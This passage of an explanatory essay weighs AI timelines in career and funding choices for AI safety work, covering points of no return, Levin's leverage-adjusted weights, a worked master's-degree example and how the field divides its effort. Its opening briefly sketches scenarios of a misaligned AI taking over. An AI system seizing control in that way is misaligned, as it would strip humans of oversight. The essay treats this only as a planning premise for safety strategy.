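- A developer has a superhuman AI that it hasn't released. Nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon have their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger.
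- Weaker AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that slowing down becomes politically impossible, while safety research falls further behind.
- AI that is good only at persuasion makes politics so tribal that no government or company will listen to warnings, or the safety community itself falls apart.

Suppose AI takes over in 2035, but political opposition makes the takeover impossible to prevent from 2031 onward. A project that finishes in 2033, before the takeover, is still two years too late to help prevent it. Kokotajlo accepted that influence might fade over several years rather than end on one day, and that the decline might already have begun. In a later edit, Kokotajlo added that a decision about graduate school should also allow for nuclear war, pandemics and other points of no return that AI doesn't cause.

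The point of no return also depends on what a person is trying to do. An engineer at a leading company may be able to fix a monitoring system a week before it matters, whereas a diplomat who wants a treaty may need to start ten years ahead. A researcher therefore has to estimate a separate point of no return for each project she is considering.

Levin, who works on AI at the funder Coefficient Giving, suggests dating the scenarios differently in *Timelines to what?* (2026), an essay on the staff blog Multiplier. He thinks the default question should be when people will make the most important decisions about AI, and that the answer should be a distribution over dates instead of a single deadline. People have probably made some of these decisions already, and will make others shortly before or after somebody builds an AI that could cause human extinction. If humanity survives, it will still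 have more of them to make, such as how to use AI to improve civilisation.

Combining probability with leverage can make the relevant dates much later. Greenblatt forecasts a 50% chance that AI R&D will be fully automated by March 2031. But when Levin asked him about the decisions, he endorsed putting roughly 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036, which places 60% after 2032.

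Kokotajlo's point makes the relevant date earlier and Levin's makes it later, but the two points are compatible. After a point of no return, people can no longer do much to prevent a takeover. If there is no takeover, they still have the later decisions to make. Someone who thinks takeover is very likely should therefore give those later decisions less weight.

### Levin's weights

The same amount of work may change some decisions more than others, so Levin also adjusts for leverage. He multiplies the importance of decisions by 3 if they fall before 2029, by 1 if they fall in 2029–2036 and by 1/3 if they fall later. He then divides each result by the total to get shares that add up to 100%. He calls these shares the DIAL distribution, short for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

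| Period | Decision importance | Multiplier | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The adjustment nearly triples the weight of the earliest period and cuts the weight of the last by two-thirds. Levin's reasons, which he takes from Greenblatt, are that early scenarios are more neglected and that work on them is easier to target.

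Levin's numbers have much weaker support than his reasons. He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. He calls the adaptation crude and says the multipliers may be "totally wrong", but he kept them because the arguments for higher ratios seemed about as good as those for lower ones. Outsiders can't check the survey's wording. The survey also predates most of the recent growth in funding, which may have made early scenarios less neglected in money, though not necessarily in skilled people.

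The result depends heavily on these multipliers. The period before 2029 would get 24% of the weight if the first multiplier were 1.5 and the last 2/3, but 64% if they were 6 and 1/6.

### Whether to take a master's degree

Levin applies his method to someone choosing between an entry-level policy job and a two-year master's in public policy (January 2027 to December 2028). The degree would make them 40% more effective each year from then until the end of 2036. After that it would make no difference, because the rest of their experience would matter more.

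The simplest approach is to plan for a single date. If the median forecast for transformative AI is the end of 2033, the job offers seven years of work before it arrives. The degree leaves five years, each worth 1.4 ordinary years, which also comes to seven. When Levin replaces the median with a probability distribution, the degree comes out slightly ahead. Its lead grows when he uses decision importance, because more of the important decisions fall in the years after graduation. The job comes out ahead once he adds the leverage multipliers.

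The following calculation is an original, simplified version of the last two steps. It assumes that a person's impact in each period is proportional to the weight of that period. Taking the degree costs them the whole weight of the period before 2029 and gains them 40% of the weight of 2029–2036, so it is the better choice if

0.4 × (weight of 2029–2036) > weight before 2029

Without the leverage adjustment, the gain is 0.4 × 45 = 18 and the loss is 15, so the degree is the better choice. With the adjustment, the gain is still 18, but the loss rises to 45.

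Levin's conclusion also holds for multipliers well below 3. At 1.2 the loss is also 18, so the degree is a net loss if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. The next table shows how much the degree would have to raise yearly impact to break even.

| Leverage before 2029, compared with 2029–2036 | Increase in yearly impact needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
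| 1.2 | 40% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 100% |

Even without any difference in leverage, the degree is only slightly better. If the importance of decisions before 2029 rose from 15% to about 17.5%, and the other shares shrank in proportion, the two options would be equally good. Forecasts have recently changed by more than that. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that in April 2026 Greenblatt had raised his probability of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The importance of decisions before 2029 need not rise as much as this forecast did, but a much smaller rise would be enough to make the options equal.

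Somebody in an entry-level job may not influence anything important in their first two years, but this applies equally to a graduate entering the field. Suppose the first two years in any policy job achieve nothing, and that the importance of 2029–2032 is spread evenly across the period. The person who starts work in 2027 then has an impact of 45 from 2029 onwards. The graduate has no impact until 2031 and then 1.4 × 32.5 = 45.5, so even this extreme assumption only makes the two options about equal.

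A better argument for the degree is that students can do useful work. With Levin's multiplier of 3, the degree would break even for someone who could achieve 60% as much while studying as in the job. That might be possible on a part-time course, or for a student who already advises a legislator.

The person could also take the job now and the degree in 2029–2030. Their total impact up to 2036 would then be 90.5 in the same units, compared with 90 if they never take the degree and 63 if they take it now. Postponing the degree therefore has about the same impact as never taking it, and they can wait until the end of 2028 to decide, when they will know more about how close AI is.

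Levin points out that a master's is a fairly flexible investment, because it helps in many futures if AI doesn't come before 2029. Research designed for a late scenario is riskier, since the researcher also has to guess what AI will look like by then. He doesn't conclude that nobody should take a master's, although he is on a four-year leave from his own and probably won't go back.

### Counting one consideration twice

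Some facts affect both probability and leverage. An AI winter, for example, would make late AI more likely and might also drive people out of the field, so that each remaining person's work achieved more. A planner should include both effects, but count each only once.

It is easy to count leverage twice when people let importance influence their forecasts. Suppose a researcher believes that early AI has a 20% chance, but plans as though it were 40% because being unprepared would be so bad. If she then also multiplies the early scenario by 3 for leverage, it gets 67% of the weight instead of 43%. She may not know that she has done this. Ord observes in *Broad Timelines* that people worried about catastrophe talk a lot about early dates because so much would follow if those dates were right. A forecast picked up from such conversations may already include leverage.

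Decision importance is particularly easy to misread in this way, because a decision can be "important" either because a lot depends on it or because people are able to change it. If Greenblatt was thinking partly of the second meaning when he put 15% before 2029, Levin's multiplier counts some of the leverage twice. The 40% after 2036 may already allow for the possibility that AI takes over before then, in which case a planner who reduces that figure for the risk of takeover counts that risk twice. Anyone asking for such estimates should specify what to include, such as how much the outcome would vary with the decisions made in each period, leaving aside who could influence them.

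Including neglect in the weights causes a different problem when a whole field uses them. Levin describes his numbers as implying an allocation, as if the field should put 44% of its effort into the period before 2029. If returns to effort are logarithmic, each period's share of effort can equal its share of probability times leverage, but only if leverage is measured as though every period had received equal effort. A multiplier for neglect is based on the unequal effort that people expect the periods to receive, so it falls as soon as the field moves people into the neglected period.

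If the multiplier of 3 came entirely from neglect, the earliest period should get 15% of all the effort ever spent, the same as its decision importance. The extra weight is good advice for one more person deciding where to work, but not a target for the field. As in the example of the 500 people, the right share of *present* effort could still be far above 15%.

### Why people with the same forecasts should choose differently

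Delaney thinks that people in key government jobs or at the leading AI developers should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about every probability.

An invented field of 100 people shows how far this can go.

| Group | People | Influence of each if AI comes early | Influence of each if AI comes late | Early divided by late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
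| Insiders at AI companies and in government | 20 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Established researchers | 40 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Students | 40 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

The insiders' influence halves by the late scenario because they may have lost their posts or their companies may have fallen behind. The students' influence quadruples because they will have had time to train.

Suppose early and late AI are equally likely, the stakes are equal and returns are logarithmic. If everybody splits their time evenly, the field brings 90 units of influence to the early scenario and 100 to the late one. If instead the insiders and half the researchers work on the early scenario, and the students and the other researchers work on the late one, each scenario gets 120 units from the same 100 people.

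The choice for each person follows from the allocation rule. Let p be the probability of early AI, and let E and L be the total influence that the field brings to the early and late scenarios. Someone with influence a in the early scenario and b in the late one should work on the early one if

a/b > ((1 − p)/p) × (E/L)

The left side is the person's own relative influence, and the right side is the same for everyone. A student who could do very little in either scenario should still work on the late one if she could do four times as much there.

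This also shows who needs to worry about forecasts. The table gives the best division of the same 100 people at different probabilities of early AI.

| Probability of early AI | Insiders | Researchers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Some on late | Late | Late |
| 20–33% | Early | Late | Late |
| 33–67% | Early | Divided | Late |
| 67–89% | Early | Early | Late |
| Above 89% | Early | Early | Some on early |

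Someone who gives early AI a 35% chance and someone who gives it 65% would offer the same advice to every insider and every student, but would disagree about what most of the researchers should do. The exact limits depend on the invented numbers. But in any field where relative influence varies this widely, much of the dispute over timelines is about what people in the middle should do.

Relative influence depends on more than age and position. Someone skilled at building student groups gets results slowly, while someone who has handled emergencies in government could be useful next month. Nationality and contacts also matter, because the country likely to lead depends on the timeline. Someone with a family to support may also be unable to leave a secure job for a project that might last only two years.

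Each person's best choice also depends on where other people work. Suppose an alarming forecast brings 30 new researchers into the field of 100, and they all work on the early scenario. E rises to 180 while L stays at 120. If early and late AI are still equally likely, the right side of the inequality is now 1.5. The insiders, whose ratio is 2, should stay where they are, but 15 of the researchers working on the early scenario should switch to the late one, which would bring both totals to 150.

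The main difficulty is that people often react to the same news at the same time. If everyone who read the forecasts of November 2026 assumed that everyone else would carry on as before, too many of them would switch to work aimed at the early scenario. Funders and career advisers can avoid this more easily because they hear about many people's plans before those people act. Ord wants them and movement builders to consider the field's whole portfolio, and each individual to ask what they can add to it.

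### What the authors recommend

The main authors reach different overall verdicts.

| Author | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Most people should focus on short timelines |
| Ord | The field should probably do more work that takes five years or more to pay off |
| Levin | Decisions before 2029 deserve extra weight, but the field's present division may be about right |
| Delaney | It is hard to know how the considerations balance |

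Greenblatt and Ord disagree less than the table suggests. Greenblatt says in a footnote that by "most people" he means at least most of the field's labour, weighted by quality. Students make up a large share of the people in a young field but a smaller share of its quality-weighted labour, so many of them could prepare for late AI without contradicting him. Ord strongly recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for early AI. He worries about the specialists, who he thinks are already hedging strongly against early AI and may even have started betting on it.

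They would still give different advice to an established researcher who could work equally well on either scenario. MacAskill and Taylor offer a partial compromise by advising direct workers to focus on earlier scenarios than funders do, but they deliberately leave probability out of their estimates, so their advice is also incomplete.

Some of Ord's advice takes almost no time away from work on short timelines, so even a researcher working entirely on AI that arrives by 2029 can follow it. He suggests that people who take late AI seriously avoid statements that would discredit them if AI took longer than expected, be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs companies and governments, and spend less time following daily AI news.

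### How the field divides its effort now

Whether the field should move towards early or late scenarios depends on how its people are already divided between them. Ord says he isn't sure, because the full portfolio is hard to know. His main evidence is that he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones. Levin suspects the field's division is about right but gives no figures.

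Dickens, who reviewed parts of the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities before the 2026 US congressional elections, had the opposite impression to Ord's. According to the review, much current AI safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, while forecasts give a 25–75% chance that it comes within 5–10 years. Dickens thinks funders neglect activities that could produce results sooner, such as drafting legislation, briefing policymakers and showing them what dangerous AI systems can do.

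Ord and Dickens may both be right, because Ord is describing the dates people cite when they call for work, whereas Dickens is describing how long the work takes to help. A policy researcher may be convinced that AI will arrive by 2030 and still write reports that will influence a law only after ten years of debate. If many people do this, the field could be arguing from early timelines while working on projects that help only if AI arrives late.

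The figures in the review can't settle the matter. Quick estimates put funding for getting governments and companies to adopt safety measures at less than 10% of funding for research. Jason Green-Lowe, using LinkedIn data, estimated that three times as many people were researching AI governance as advocating for it. Both figures classify work by type, which is a poor guide to how soon it could have an effect. A company could use research on a safety technique for today's models within months, while advocacy for an international treaty might take a decade. Dickens also spent only three months on the review, focused on AI risk advocacy and animal welfare, and made no serious attempt to measure how much work goes into research and advocacy overall.

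Delaney suggested that somebody should analyse how much effort goes towards each timeline. They could sample grants and staff, and ask when each project could first affect a decision and how much of its value would remain if AI arrived ten years later. The answers would separate work that helps only in early scenarios, work that helps only in late ones and work that helps in both. Asking people which timelines they intend to work on wouldn't be enough, since the disagreement between Ord and Dickens may come from the gap between people's intentions and their projects.
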